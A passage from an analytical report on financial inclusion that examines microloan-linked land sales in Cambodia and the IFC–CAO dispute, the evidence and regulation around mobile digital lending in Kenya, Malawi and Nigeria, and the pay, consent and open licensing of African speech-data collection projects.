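Village chiefs added to the pressure. A 2017 government order barred local officials from demanding repayment on a lender's behalf, yet five of the six lenders still had policies of asking for their help. IFC and one of the lenders argue that chiefs may legitimately mediate disputes. A villager who is unsure whether the lender belongs to the state may see a summons from the chief as an official order to pay.

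None of this necessarily appears in a lender's accounts, where a loan that a family repays by selling its field looks the same as one it repays from a good harvest.

### How common it is

Household surveys give the best idea of scale. Germany's development ministry commissioned one, published in 2022, and the lenders' trade body, the Cambodia Microfinance Association, commissioned another, published in 2023. Together they covered 4,650 households, and both found that about 6% of borrowers had sold land to repay microloans. CAO estimates from this that there are more than 30,000 such sales a year nationally. The surveys' agreement is persuasive because the trade body had no incentive to report a high figure. The association's survey also found that 24% of households spent more than 70% of their monthly income on debt.

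Surveys are less clear about coercion. In one survey of 2,939 borrowers, 2% reported pressure to sell something to make a payment. The German-commissioned study concluded that abusive collection was rare, at under 1% of cases. Most people who sold land may therefore have done so because they were short of money, not because anyone threatened them. Or lenders who hold the title may seldom need to make threats. A question about pressure can't easily distinguish these explanations.

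A survey of this kind also cannot show what would have happened without the loan. A family that sold a field after an illness might have sold it anyway, perhaps sooner. None of the six randomised trials of microcredit took place in Cambodia.

Human Rights Watch interviewed 56 Indigenous residents and community leaders in Ratanakiri, and 52 of them had microloans and described being trapped in debt. Because every borrower in this group was in trouble, the interviews can't show how common such trouble is among borrowers in general, but they do give a detailed account of how lending works from the borrower's side. Credit officers also told Human Rights Watch that their employers approved large loans to people because they had valuable land.

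Human Rights Watch also recorded four suicides that followed acute anxiety about microloans, though causes are hard to establish in such cases. The Cambodia Microfinance Association commissioned an investigation into suicides that the press reported in 2023, and the investigation found no evidence of a link to microloans. CAO asked for a copy but did not get one, and relatives told CAO that debt had been a factor. Amret told Human Rights Watch that it does not tolerate coercive collection and could not investigate anonymous accounts.

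The evidence in the CAO case is mostly borrowers' testimony, and only two borrowers could show papers for a land transfer. But CAO also read the lenders' internal documents, which are stronger evidence than the testimony because the lenders wrote them. In their training materials, some lenders told staff to put psychological pressure on late payers and urge them to sell land. One lender instructed staff in its policy to encourage clients to sell their collateral and to ask local officials to help.

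There is also evidence that microfinance has helped borrowers. IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026) cites a 2019 World Bank study that found the share of households borrowing from formal lenders quadrupled between 2004 and 2016. People who had depended on moneylenders got longer loans at lower interest. In a 2021 report by a microfinance fund that IFC part-owns, at least 72% of the Cambodian borrowers surveyed said their lives had improved overall. CAO itself accepts that microfinance helped Cambodians to invest and to buy houses.

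The World Bank's finding about moneylenders seems to contradict Human Rights Watch's finding that borrowers went to moneylenders to repay microloans, but both can be right. The World Bank's figures stop in 2016, and average loan sizes grew particularly fast over the next three years. A household's first microloan may free it from a moneylender, but the household may go back to one to repay a later loan.

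### Warnings since 2009

Researchers, officials and bodies including IFC had warned of over-indebtedness for more than a decade before the complaint.

| Years | Warnings | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | Researchers with World Bank funding call inability to repay a "grave concern". CGAP puts Cambodia at high risk of over-indebtedness. | A credit bureau opens with IFC's support. |
| 2013–2017 | A Cambodian institute and IFC warn of over-indebtedness. The prime minister calls on lenders to act. | Lenders adopt voluntary limits on multiple loans and refinancing. The government caps interest and bars local officials from collecting debts. |
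| 2019–2021 | The World Bank warns that debt is rising quickly relative to household spending. Consultants working for IFC report maximum market saturation. Rights groups report land loss. | The central bank tells lenders how to restructure loans during the pandemic. |
| 2022–2025 | The surveys find land sales. Human Rights Watch reports on Ratanakiri. | Lenders adopt a code of conduct and a standard contract. The central bank creates a consumer protection department, and a national complaints centre opens. |

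Some of these measures worked, and by May 2024 the riskiest kind of refinancing had fallen below the industry's own limit of 5%. But the early rules were voluntary, and evidence that anyone enforced the later ones is hard to find. The National Bank of Cambodia, the central bank, did not answer when Human Rights Watch asked for examples of penalties against microlenders. All six lenders in the CAO case earned client-protection certificates between 2015 and 2021, when they were making many of the disputed loans.

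Investment continued throughout. IFC invested more than $400 million in Cambodian microlenders over ten years, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). IFC says it chose to stay because poor people needed the credit, especially in the pandemic, and because it could push responsible lenders to improve.

### Who counts as affected

Two Cambodian organisations, LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia, brought the complaint to CAO in February 2022 on behalf of the 18 borrowers. The borrowers had loans from one or more of six lenders that IFC had financed directly or through funds. CAO judges whether IFC has followed its own environmental and social policy, which commits it to ensuring that the costs of development do not fall disproportionately on poor or vulnerable people.

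CAO found in October 2025 that IFC had known the risks but had never required lenders to identify or protect vulnerable borrowers, because it treated harm to borrowers as outside the policy. CAO found nothing in the policy that excluded borrowers. It concluded that the harm to all 18 was related to IFC's failure, and recommended that IFC work with the lenders on a relief programme for over-indebted borrowers, with debt forgiveness among the options.

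IFC replied in February 2026 that the harms were serious but that CAO had misread the policy. IFC says the policy was written to protect workers and surrounding communities from the business activity its money supports. If a borrower uses a loan to grow cassava, IFC argues, the policy covers the farming but not the loan contract. IFC deals with that contract under its consumer protection principles, as most development banks do. It accused CAO of widening the policy and then retroactively finding a breach of the wider version.

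IFC also disputed the link between its money and the harm. All 18 borrowers had loans from other lenders, some since 2007, and had lived through droughts, floods and the pandemic, so IFC argued that no single loan could have caused their over-indebtedness. No lender had enforced its claim on their land. IFC offered a consultant to take the 18 cases through the lenders' own complaint systems, which might lead to longer repayment periods or lower interest. It did not offer debt forgiveness, which it said fell outside the restructuring options in national regulations.

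IFC's reading of the policy is defensible, since the text defines social impacts in terms of workers and the surrounding community. Oddly, though, under this reading a neighbour would count as affected if the cassava farmer's pesticide ran into their stream, but the farmer would not if they lost the field to repay the loan.

The consumer protection principles could fill the gap if IFC checked that lenders followed them. CAO found that IFC reviewed lenders' written policies before investing but did not monitor their compliance with the principles afterwards. IFC says it makes annual visits, but it accepts that its monitoring needs strengthening and is introducing formal procedures. Every lender in a chain of refinancing could truthfully argue that no single loan did the damage, but if that argument excused them all, nobody would be responsible.

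IFC's strongest objection concerns Indigenous borrowers. Seven of the 18 had pledged plots that overlapped with land belonging to their whole community, and later sold the plots. CAO wanted IFC to stop lenders accepting such plots as collateral. IFC answered that five of the seven had sold to members of the same community. It also argued that a strict rule might lead lenders to avoid Indigenous people altogether, which is a real danger.

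Yet these loans also contributed to enclosure. Land under a communal title cannot be mortgaged, and a community must hand in its members' individual soft titles to get one. Human Rights Watch found communities that had abandoned their applications for communal titles because lenders were holding the soft titles.

On 23 June 2026 IFC's Board approved management's plan, according to CAO's case page, *Cambodia*. The Board stated that "there has been no policy noncompliance" and left CAO to monitor the help for the 18 borrowers. CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned, and the Board accepted her resignation and thanked her in a statement published on 25 June (IFC, 2026). In early July the Board told CAO to suspend its other microlending cases and take no new ones. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) counts ten suspended cases in Cambodia and one in Rwanda.

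FinDev Gateway's *Joint Statement Responds to IFC Board Decisions on Cambodia Microfinance* (2026) describes the suspension as a pause while the Board discusses the policy. Researchers had already urged IFC to write borrowers' risks into its safeguards when it next revises them. In *World Bank Board Denies Recourse to Millions of Victims of Predatory Lending*, Inclusive Development International calls on the Board to publish how each member voted. The pause also stopped a process that was producing results. Nine of the other Cambodian complaints had gone to mediation, and some had ended in agreements. IFC objected that these mediations undermined the local complaint systems it was trying to build.

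Any programme that funds inclusion through a local company can end up in the same position. IFC reports that funding from it and its partners helped three Cambodian lenders serve about 400,000 small businesses and borrowers a year between 2020 and 2024. A family that sells its farm to keep up its payments still counts as served. The funder has a reason to count such families because its purpose is to reach them, but unless its rules also treat them as people it might harm, none of its staff is responsible for finding out what happened to them.

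### The five questions

1. **Is the person better off than if left out?** Many probably are, since they got cheaper and longer loans than moneylenders offered. About 6% of borrowers sold land to repay, and those who lost most of their farmland are probably worse off. Without a trial, nobody can say how the average borrower would have done without the loan.

2. **Who takes most of the gain?** No study here sets the two sides' gains together. ACLEDA, the largest of the six lenders, made a net profit of $148 million in 2023 on $6.6 billion of loans, but it is now a general bank and microloans are only part of its business.

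3. **What does leaving cost?** A borrower has to repay everything to get the title back. For someone without the cash, that can mean selling the land, which is also the outside option. The fruit pickers of Ceres had no land to fall back on when they entered the market, and some Cambodian farmers lost theirs after they had entered it.

4. **Who can change the terms?** The central bank can, and it has capped interest and required standard contracts. Funders can write conditions into their investments. Borrowers can complain to the lender or the new national centre, but 17 of the 18 told IFC that they had not known of any such channel. The Board has closed the route through CAO for now.

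5. **Who bears the cost of failure?** Mostly the borrower's household. Unlike in Andhra Pradesh, a failed harvest can cost a family its farm while the lender gets its money back. A lender that works through mobile phones holds no title deeds, so it needs some other way to make people repay.

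## Mobile loans in Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria

People who borrow by phone repay to keep access to further loans or to stay off a credit bureau's list of defaulters. Kenyans got the first digital loans in 2012, when the phone company Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched M-Shwari. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 survey in which 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on a digital loan and fewer than 5% on a microfinance loan.

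### From phone records to a loan

M-Shwari lends through M-PESA, Safaricom's mobile money service, which lets people hold and send money by phone. People can apply once they have had a mobile money account for six months, and their score depends on how they have used it. No loan officer takes part. Borrowers receive and repay the loan through the same account.

*Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) describes how customers were scored for Kutchova, a similar loan that the phone company Airtel relaunched in Malawi in July 2019. A scoring firm used mobile money records to estimate how profitable each of 590,000 customers would be as a borrower, and converted the estimate into a score between 374 and 912. The roughly 44,000 people who scored 834 or more qualified for a loan. The cut-off reflected the partner bank's budget, which was meant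 to cover about 50,000 borrowers, including some from an earlier launch. The bank then said it was short of funds, and just under 27,000 people got access in 2019. Two-thirds of those who qualified could borrow no more than 1,000 kwacha ($1.40), roughly the price of a kilogram of maize flour.

Smartphone apps can read far more than payment records. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) uses data from an app lender with more than 3 million borrowers in Kenya. The lender could see sums of money and M-PESA balances in customers' text messages, the phone towers they had passed, the size of their contact lists and the share of their contacts who had repaid loans on time. It did not necessarily use all of this in its scores. Heeks calls this kind of knowledge legibility, and here it includes knowledge of friends and relatives who never asked for a loan.

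The first loan is usually small, and the limit rises as the customer repays. The Nigerian lender that Björkegren and colleagues studied offers loans from 1,000 naira ($2.60) to 200,000 naira ($528), which is more than six months' pay at the minimum wage. Customers who default can't apply again. The prospect of another loan therefore encourages repayment, as neighbours did for Spandana and land titles did in Cambodia.

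TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to prove borrowers can repay before approving loans* reports that Kenyan lenders raise loan limits based on repayment history without fully assessing whether the customer can take on more debt. Someone who borrows from one app to repay another looks reliable to both, and both may offer larger loans.

### The price of a two-week loan

Kutchova charges 10% for a 15-day loan. A year contains about 24.3 such periods, so the simple yearly rate is about 243%. If the borrower adds each fee to the next loan, the debt grows by 10% every 15 days. A debt of 100 would then become about 1,017 in a year, a compound rate of about 917%.

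| Loan | Charge | Simple yearly rate | Compounded yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Shwari, Kenya | 7.5% for 30 days | 91% | 141% |
| Kutchova, Malawi | 10% for 15 days | 243% | 917% |
| App loan, Nigeria | 15–22% for 28 days | 195–287% | 518–1,236% |

The simple rate fits someone who is in debt all year and pays each fee with their own money. The compounded rate fits someone who covers every fee by borrowing more, which Kutchova doesn't allow directly because customers must repay one loan before taking another. Neither rate is much use to someone who borrows once. That person pays 100 kwacha (about 14 US cents) on a loan of 1,000 kwacha, plus 80 kwacha to withdraw the money as cash.

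Other credit in Malawi is expensive too. Savings groups charged their members a little over 20% for about two months, and moneylenders charged around 36%. Four Kutchova loans in a row would cost 40% over the same period. People who kept borrowing were paying about what a moneylender would charge, though they got the money at once and without having to ask anyone.

### People on either side of the cut-off

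When a lender approves loans using a cut-off score, access to a loan is close to random for customers near the cut-off. In Malawi, a customer who scored 833 was almost identical to one who scored 834, but only the second could borrow. If customers just below and just above the cut-off differ later on, access to the loan is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity. It works only if customers can't manipulate their scores to get over the cut-off, and its results hold for people near the cut-off, who may differ from the lender's best customers.

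Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack (2021) used this method on M-Shwari. In the Kenyan sample, 89% of people had faced at least one sudden loss or expense in the previous six months, and 68% of those had cut their spending to cope. People just above M-Shwari's cut-off were 6.3 percentage points less likely to forgo spending after such a shock, but at least 60% of people with access still had to go without something.

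In Malawi, 34% of customers just above the cutoff for loan eligibility took at least one loan within nine months. They borrowed only about $5.70 each over the whole period. Among people just below the cutoff, 55% said they were satisfied with their financial well-being, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those just above it. Brailovskaya and colleagues found no significant effect on debt, savings or a broader index of financial security, although their estimates for debt and savings were imprecise. Almost nobody used the loans to cope with an emergency. Among emergencies that cost anything, the median cost was $26, while most customers could borrow $1.40.

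The Nigerian study was a randomised trial of 46,937 people who installed a lender's smartphone app between August 2019 and February 2020. Björkegren and colleagues ran it with the lender, which *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022) identifies as Branch, which also lends in Kenya. The lender approved half of the applicants whatever their credit score, unless the application raised a fraud alert, and approved the other half only if they scored high enough. It also randomly varied the size of the first loan, from about $3 to $36.

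About three months later, people who would otherwise have been turned down were borrowing about $30 more in total. Their subjective well-being was 0.281 standard deviations higher, mostly because they reported fewer symptoms of depression. That is a large effect, in the range found for cash grants costing 10 to 20 times as much to deliver. Larger first loans made no significant difference. The trial ruled out large effects in either direction on income, spending, resilience and women's economic power. The journal version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern.

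The study's weak point is that the people who answered may not represent everyone invited. The researchers invited all 46,937 people by text message and analysed interviews with 1,618, about one in 29. They weighted the answers to correct for different response rates between the groups, but weighting can't capture the experience of people who ignored the message, and people avoiding a lender may well ignore texts about loans. Among those who replied, 94% of borrowers did not regret borrowing. About 23% of borrowers had defaulted at least once.

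On average, the Nigerian applicants put the chance that they would borrow again from the lender within 30 days at 62%, but only 42% did so. One worry about short-term loans in rich countries is the opposite, that people underestimate how often they will borrow again.

### What late payers are worth to a lender

The Malawi team found the loan product confusing, though they had expected it to be simple. Airtel's published terms listed a late fee of 2.5% for every 15 days, but Airtel charged 12.5% as soon as a loan was late and a further 10% after another 15 days, and the total charge could reach 32.5%. The phone menu for requesting a loan did not mention late fees. First-time borrowers learned the real figure from a text message 22 hours before the deadline, and the researchers learned it only when Airtel gave them its loan records.

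Borrowers repaid 38% of loans in full and on time, 47% in full but late, 4% in part and 11% not at all. VoxEU puts the average cost of the loans repaid in full but late at 27%, compared with 10% for those repaid on time. For about one late loan in five, the borrower had the money in their account when the deadline passed, and Airtel then deducted it automatically, with the fee added.

Late fees also covered the losses from defaults. On average, Airtel and its bank recovered about 105% of what they lent, so the product could be profitable even though about 15% of loans defaulted. A loan repaid more than 15 days late brought in 32.5% of its value, over three times as much as one repaid on time.

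Brailovskaya and colleagues suspect that the scoring firm was really predicting repayment, but they point out that the most profitable customers are those who pay late, and they expect later scoring to take account of that. A lender that trained its model on profit would select people just solvent enough to pay the fines. Nobody has shown that a lender did this deliberately, but the incentive exists, and neither a customer nor a regulator could tell from the score whether it was happening.

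Lenders can lose money on bad loans. In July 2019 Airtel advertised Kutchova to eligible customers, who took out more than 2,000 loans in one day, compared with about 1,000 in a normal week. These borrowers repaid less reliably than others, and on average the lender got back less than it had lent them.

Only 29% of borrowers knew the exact fee, and fewer than half knew there was a late fee. To test whether explaining the terms would help people borrow better, the researchers randomly divided 26,467 newly eligible customers into four groups. The first received text messages with the main terms and a 15-minute automated call that covered the fee, the due date and the risk of default through a story about a shopkeeper choosing how to pay for stock. The second received the same messages and a three-minute call that only mentioned the product. The third received only the messages, and the fourth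 received nothing.

According to J-PAL's *Digital Credit Literacy Campaign in Malawi*, the long call raised knowledge of the 10% fee by 18 percentage points, from 30%. But over nine months, people who got the call were 1.9 percentage points more likely to take a loan than the group that got nothing, 40.6% of whom borrowed. They were also 1.6 points more likely to default at least once, compared with a default rate of 19.7% in that group. They were no worse at repaying any one loan, but they took out more loans.

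Most people who heard the call said they learned from it that the loans were cheaper than they had thought. That may have been a reasonable conclusion, given the other loans available in Malawi. But the call gave the late fee as 2.5%, which the researchers had taken from Airtel's published terms. Financial education can't protect borrowers when a lender charges something other than its stated price.

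The extra defaults may not have been a disaster either. Airtel threatened to report defaulters to a credit bureau but told the researchers privately that it had never done so. The actual penalty was losing access to Kutchova, and some people may sensibly have decided not to repay a debt of $1.40. The same decision had worse consequences in Kenya, where lenders did report defaulters.

### A lender's own data

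Chen and colleagues found much larger benefits in Kenya than the earlier studies had. Their data came from an app lender they do not name. From April 2018, the lender had randomly approved some applicants its credit score would have rejected, to test the score. The researchers compared 5,023 of these borrowers with 4,352 similar applicants the lender turned down. Relative to the comparison group, the borrowers reported 20.8% higher monthly incomes after getting loans and were 23.5% more likely to be in work. Data from their phones also showed larger payments, travel to more cities and 26.8% more text messages.

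Researchers can use lenders' data to answer questions that a short phone survey can't, and random approval is a strong starting point. But in the main analysis, the researchers could see how someone was doing only if that person applied for another loan. People who did well with the first loan are likely to reapply, while those who defaulted on it probably aren't. The researchers matched each borrower with a rejected applicant who had also reapplied, but this still leaves out the borrowers who didn't come back.

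They tried to get round this with data that the app had collected automatically, whether or not the person reapplied. The results for payments and travel were similar. But this check leaves out anyone who deleted the app, which borrowers have an obvious reason to do when a lender is chasing them, and it could not cover income or employment. Some of the extra text messages may also have been reminders from lenders. The finding that income rose by a fifth is therefore weaker evidence than the Nigerian finding that income hardly moved, though the Kenyan study covers a longer period.

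### How a zero average can hide serious harm

Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* summarises the evidence as of January 2024. It draws on a joint report with the Center for Effective Global Action (CEGA), the research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that funded most of the studies. The average borrower did not benefit economically but felt a little better. No causal study found harm, but surveys and market monitoring showed rising debt stress, hidden prices, overcharging and abusive debt collection.

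The best-known figure on harm comes from Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit*. By 2020 lenders had reported 3.2 million Kenyans to credit bureaus as bad payers, and most of the defaults involved mobile loans. A negative listing can stop someone from getting credit elsewhere, which harms a trader about to apply for a bank loan much more than someone who had no chance of getting one.

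Some lenders also used the borrower's contact list to collect debts, messaging relatives, friends or employers to shame the borrower into paying. No survey has counted how often this happened. In one case, Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner announced a penalty of 2.975 million shillings (about $20,000) in September 2023 against Mulla Pride, which runs the lending apps KeCredit and Faircash. The company had obtained people's names and numbers from third parties and sent them threatening messages and calls.

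Lenders can also get data from outside finance. Gianluca Iazzolino and Laura Mann have written about Kenyan farm platforms whose data on farmers fed into credit records. A farmer who joins for advice or cheaper seed is also building a file for lenders. The file can help a farmer with no bank history. In Ghana, the Mergdata platform uses records of crop production to offer farmers six-month loans of about $40. Robinson and colleagues list the rate as 4% a month, with no charge for the first three months. That schedule suits a harvest far better than repayment in 15 days. The same file could also count against a farmer after a drought.

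None of this contradicts the trials. Suppose an app lends to 100 people, and 95 of them save 100 shillings each because they would otherwise have bought on credit at a more expensive shop. The other five lose 1,900 shillings each, perhaps by selling stock to pay the fees. Total gains and losses are both 9,500 shillings, so the average effect is zero. Reporting only that average would be accurate but would miss the five people's losses.

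Such a minority is also hard to detect. If half of the 1,618 people in the Nigerian survey had received automatic approval, and the loans had badly hurt 3% of them, that would be about two dozen people, and ordinary differences in income would hide their losses. Pooling trials, as Rachel Meager did for microcredit, would help, but there are not yet enough comparable trials of digital credit.

M-Shwari reported borrowers to a credit bureau if they had not repaid within 120 days, so a survey three months after the first loan, like the one in Nigeria, would be too early to detect the effects of a listing.

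The loans in the studies were also very small. In half of the studies of digital loans' effects on welfare, the average loan was under $3. Airtel could charge at most 325 kwacha, or about 45 US cents, on a loan of 1,000 kwacha, which is too little to ruin a business. The Central Bank of Kenya's figures for May 2026 work out to an average of about 18,000 shillings ($138) per loan from licensed lenders. According to Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341 as more Kenyans borrow for food*, part of the demand is for basic needs. The reassuring results from Malawi are weak evidence about the effects of loans a hundred times as large.

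Robinson and colleagues reviewed eight studies and found that the borrowers in them were younger, richer and much better educated than the average person in their countries. The Malawian sample had an average income of about $2,500 a year, in a country where output per head was $625. The researchers had also worked with major lenders that agreed to take part, so the studies probably left out lenders that threaten their customers' relatives.

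As in Hyderabad, competing lenders can also make a study understate the effect of credit, because a Kenyan just below one lender's cut-off may have several other lenders' apps. This was less of a problem in Malawi, where no other phone company offered such loans until the end of 2020, although many people borrowed airtime on similar terms.

The count of 3.2 million has no comparison group, and some of those people would have defaulted on debts to a shop or a bank if the apps had not existed. Dissatisfied customers are also far more likely than satisfied ones to contact regulators and newspapers. The descriptive evidence can show that certain practices existed and that many people were in default, but not how much worse off the loans left them. A study that followed defaulters for a year or two, alongside similar people whom a lender had turned down, would come much closer to measuring that.

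### Kenya's lending rules since 2022

For most of the first decade, many app lenders worked outside the central bank's supervision. Parliament changed the law in December 2021, and Kenya Law's *The Central Bank of Kenya (Digital Credit Providers) Regulations* (2022) gives the rules that followed:

- Lenders need a licence, and the central bank must approve any new loan product or change to an existing one. Customers get 30 days' notice of a change.
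- Lenders must take reasonable steps to assess whether a customer can repay.
- They may not use a borrower's phone contacts to chase a debt, post personal details online to shame the borrower, or threaten anyone.
- They may not report a debt of 1,000 shillings (about $8) or less to a credit bureau, and must usually warn the customer 30 days before reporting a larger one.
- Once a borrower stops paying, the interest a lender can recover may not exceed the principal then outstanding.

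Kenya's rules prohibit licensed lenders from raising late fees without notice, as Airtel did in Malawi. They also specifically ban lenders from messaging a borrower's contacts. But lenders can still collect whatever information they reasonably need to assess a customer, so an app may still be able to read a borrower's contact list for scoring.

The rules also exclude banks, microfinance banks and savings cooperatives, which other laws cover. M-Shwari is a bank's product, and Branch operates in Kenya as a microfinance bank, so the rules don't apply to two of the best-known mobile lenders.

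The Central Bank of Kenya was slow to license lenders. By July 2026 it had received more than 800 applications and licensed 252 lenders, according to its *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026). The total had reached 281 by 1 October, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). Meanwhile, digital loans outstanding doubled in the year to June 2026, reaching 153.8 billion shillings ($1.18 billion), according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026). Some of the growth in licensed lenders' loans reflects the larger number of licences, as Capital FM's *CBK* (2026) reported of an earlier rise.

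TechCabal, using central bank data, reports that borrowers still default on more than 80% of loans below 1,000 shillings and about 69% of those between 1,000 and 5,000. Overall default rates for digital lenders have been as high as 40%, more than twice the rate at banks. The ban on reporting the smallest debts may explain part of the high default rate on small loans, since a borrower who owes 900 shillings risks little by not paying. But the smallest loans also go to new customers, whom lenders know least about, and the figures don't show how much each factor contributes. Defaults on this scale also suggest that many lenders have either ignored the duty to assess ability to repay or interpreted it very loosely.

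The Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026), published to support new regulations, refers to gains but accepts that "many challenges continued". The new regulations would replace the 2022 ones and cover all lenders that do not take deposits, whether or not they lend by phone. The cost-benefit section discusses banks that break banking law, although the regulations are for lenders that are not banks. It concludes that the regulations "will not impact the Public" and does not estimate what they would do for borrowers.

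In March 2026 seven regulators published a separate proposal that goes further, *The Financial Consumer Protection Framework for Kenya (Draft)* (Central Bank of Kenya, 2026). Before giving credit, a lender would have to make a reasonable assessment, based on reliable information about income, spending and existing debts, that the customer could repay "without financial hardship". TechCabal describes this as a major shift, though it is a smaller one for licensed app lenders, who have had a similar duty since 2022. Banks and phone companies would come under the same standard, and lenders would have to document their reasons.

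The draft also has rules for algorithms, including those that use AI. Before using one, a lender would have to assess the risk of harm to customers, find out how the program works and test that its results are objective and consistent. It would have to tell customers which decisions an algorithm makes and give them reasonable time to think before they commit to a loan. Some evidence supports the last requirement. Robinson and colleagues describe a study of an online lender in Mexico in which borrowers who happened to wait longer for their money were more likely to repay it.

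Public comments on the draft closed on 28 April 2026. The draft will not create new legal duties for lenders until each regulator has written the standards into its own rules, but the regulators expect firms to start adapting before then.

A strict check of ability to repay would turn away some of the people it is meant to protect, because many Kenyans earn irregular cash incomes that they can't document. In the Nigerian trial, the people whose well-being rose were those whom the lender's normal score would have rejected. Lenders might also respond by collecting more personal data. *Kenyan digital lenders tighten customer verification as CBK rules bite* (Amadala, 2026) reports that Tala, one of the largest apps, now requires a national identity card and a live selfie. This reduces fraud but also adds a photograph to the data the lender holds on each borrower.

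A good affordability check would need to distinguish a trader with an uneven but adequate income from someone borrowing from one app to pay another. The phone records that lenders already hold may be better for this than a payslip. Lenders currently choose what to predict from those records, and predicting whether a borrower will repay is different from predicting whether they can do so without hardship. The draft would make the ability to repay without hardship the legal test.

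### The five questions

1. **Is the person better off than if left out?** On average, probably a little. People in Nigeria felt better, people in Malawi were more satisfied with their finances and fewer Kenyans had to forgo spending after a shock. These results mostly come from small loans to people near or below a lender's cut-off. Nobody has measured the effect on the minority who defaulted and ended up on a credit bureau's list.

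2. **Who takes most of the gain?** Lenders have not published the accounts that would settle it. In Malawi the lender got back about 105% of what it lent, before its own costs, and late payers contributed far more than people who paid on time. Lenders also keep the data.

3. **What does leaving cost?** Very little for someone who has repaid, who can simply stop. Someone who moves to another lender may have to start again with a small limit. In Malawi a customer who changes phone number has to wait six months to qualify again. Someone who has defaulted can't leave a credit bureau's record behind so easily.

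4. **Who can change the terms?** In Malawi the lender did so without telling its customers. In Kenya the central bank must approve changes by the lenders it licenses under the 2022 rules. Borrowers have hundreds of lenders to choose from, which helps only if they can compare the prices.

5. **Who bears the cost of failure?** The lender loses the principal on a small loan and recovers much of it through other customers' fees. A defaulting borrower loses access to credit, sometimes from every lender. Friends and relatives have paid as well, through threatening messages about debts that were not theirs, because their numbers were in somebody's phone. Projects that collect speech and text in under-resourced languages can also affect people who never signed up, since a language belongs to everyone who speaks it.

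## Collecting speech and text in under-resourced languages

A speech recogniser learns to turn sound into text from many hours of recordings paired with transcripts. For English, developers can find these in audiobooks and subtitled videos. Most languages have nothing comparable. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol et al., 2026) reports that over 50 of Kenya's more than 60 languages have no publicly available digital resources. Some of the existing African recordings are Bible readings, which are little help in recognising a farmer's question about a sick goat.

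Written text can be just as hard to use. Yorùbá, spoken mainly in Nigeria, uses marks to distinguish *ọwọ́* (hand) from *owó* (money), but many public datasets leave them out. Ajao (2026), in *Power Asymmetries, Bias, and AI*, objects to calling such languages "low-resource" because many have millions of speakers and a long written tradition. Ajao prefers "under-supported" because colonial governments favoured European languages in schools and publishing, which shaped what could later be digitised. Anyone who wants a good speech tool in these languages usually has to create the data first.

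### From a phone recording to a dataset

The Kenyan project belongs to African Next Voices, a group of collections in several African countries. It gathered about 3,000 hours of speech in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali from roughly 4,700 people. Local organisers, often respected figures in their area, recruited speakers and showed them how to record on a phone app. About a quarter of the speech is sentences read off the screen. For the rest, people talked for up to 90 seconds about a question or a picture, because reading aloud loses the pauses, dialect and switching between languages that a system has to handle in real use.

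The app checked each recording for background noise before accepting it, and then a person listened to it. Depending on the language, validators rejected between 1.5% and 5% of the read sentences and between 6% and 17% of the unscripted speech, nearly always for poor sound. Native speakers transcribed the unscripted speech word for word, marking long pauses and words from other languages, and a checker reviewed the transcripts. Transcription is slow and costs more than recording. Wanzare and colleagues published with only 60% of the unscripted Dholuo speech transcribed.

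Speakers earned 2,000 shillings, about $16, for each hour of speech that passed validation. In pilot trials, an hour of raw audio held about 350 read sentences, and a validated hour needed 800 to 1,000. On those figures, a reader had to record for two to three hours to earn the 2,000 shillings, which is about $5 to $7 an hour. The project set its rates above Kenya's minimum wage, so this was decent pay for casual work. But the total for 3,000 hours was small, at about $46,000, or roughly $10 a person.

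Organisers struggled to recruit people over 50 and, in some areas, women. Some participants did not want to share their identity and phone numbers, and the app often failed on older, cheaper phones. Almost two-thirds of participants had been to college or university, so a system trained on their voices may understand elderly herders less well.

Other projects pay by the sentence. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a Nigerian speech translation project, paid each speaker $15 for about 250 sentences and translators 50 cents a sentence.

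### What an open licence allows

The Kenyan project published its recordings under a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence (CC BY 4.0). The South African part of African Next Voices uses the same licence, which lets anyone copy, change and build on the data for any purpose, including a commercial one, provided that they credit the makers and note their changes (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025, *Swivuriso*). A company abroad can therefore train a paid dictation service on the Kikuyu recordings, keep the model to itself and give Kenya nothing in return except an acknowledgement.

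The permission also lasts even if a speaker changes her mind. She can ask the project to delete her clips, but she can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded. Some consent forms allow much narrower use. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a form used in Ghana that covers research only and lets people withdraw at any point, though a withdrawal is hard to carry out once a recording is public.

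Both African Next Voices projects added ethical conditions. The Kenyan one forbids surveillance, discrimination and exploitation, and the South African one restricts voice cloning. The legal force of these conditions is doubtful, because the accompanying Creative Commons licence allows use for any purpose. The Kenyan project at least asks users to fill in a request form, so it knows who has the data. The licence covers only copyright and similar rights, so privacy law may still protect a recognisable voice, if the speaker finds out how it is being used and can afford to complain.

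### How Te Hiku Media kept its recordings

Te Hiku Media, in the far north of New Zealand, chose not to release its recordings openly. It is a charity that belongs to five iwi (tribes) and began in 1990 as an iwi radio station, according to the national broadcaster, RNZ (2024). By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Te Hiku set out to automate the transcription with money from New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund and help from a local company, Dragonfly Data Science.

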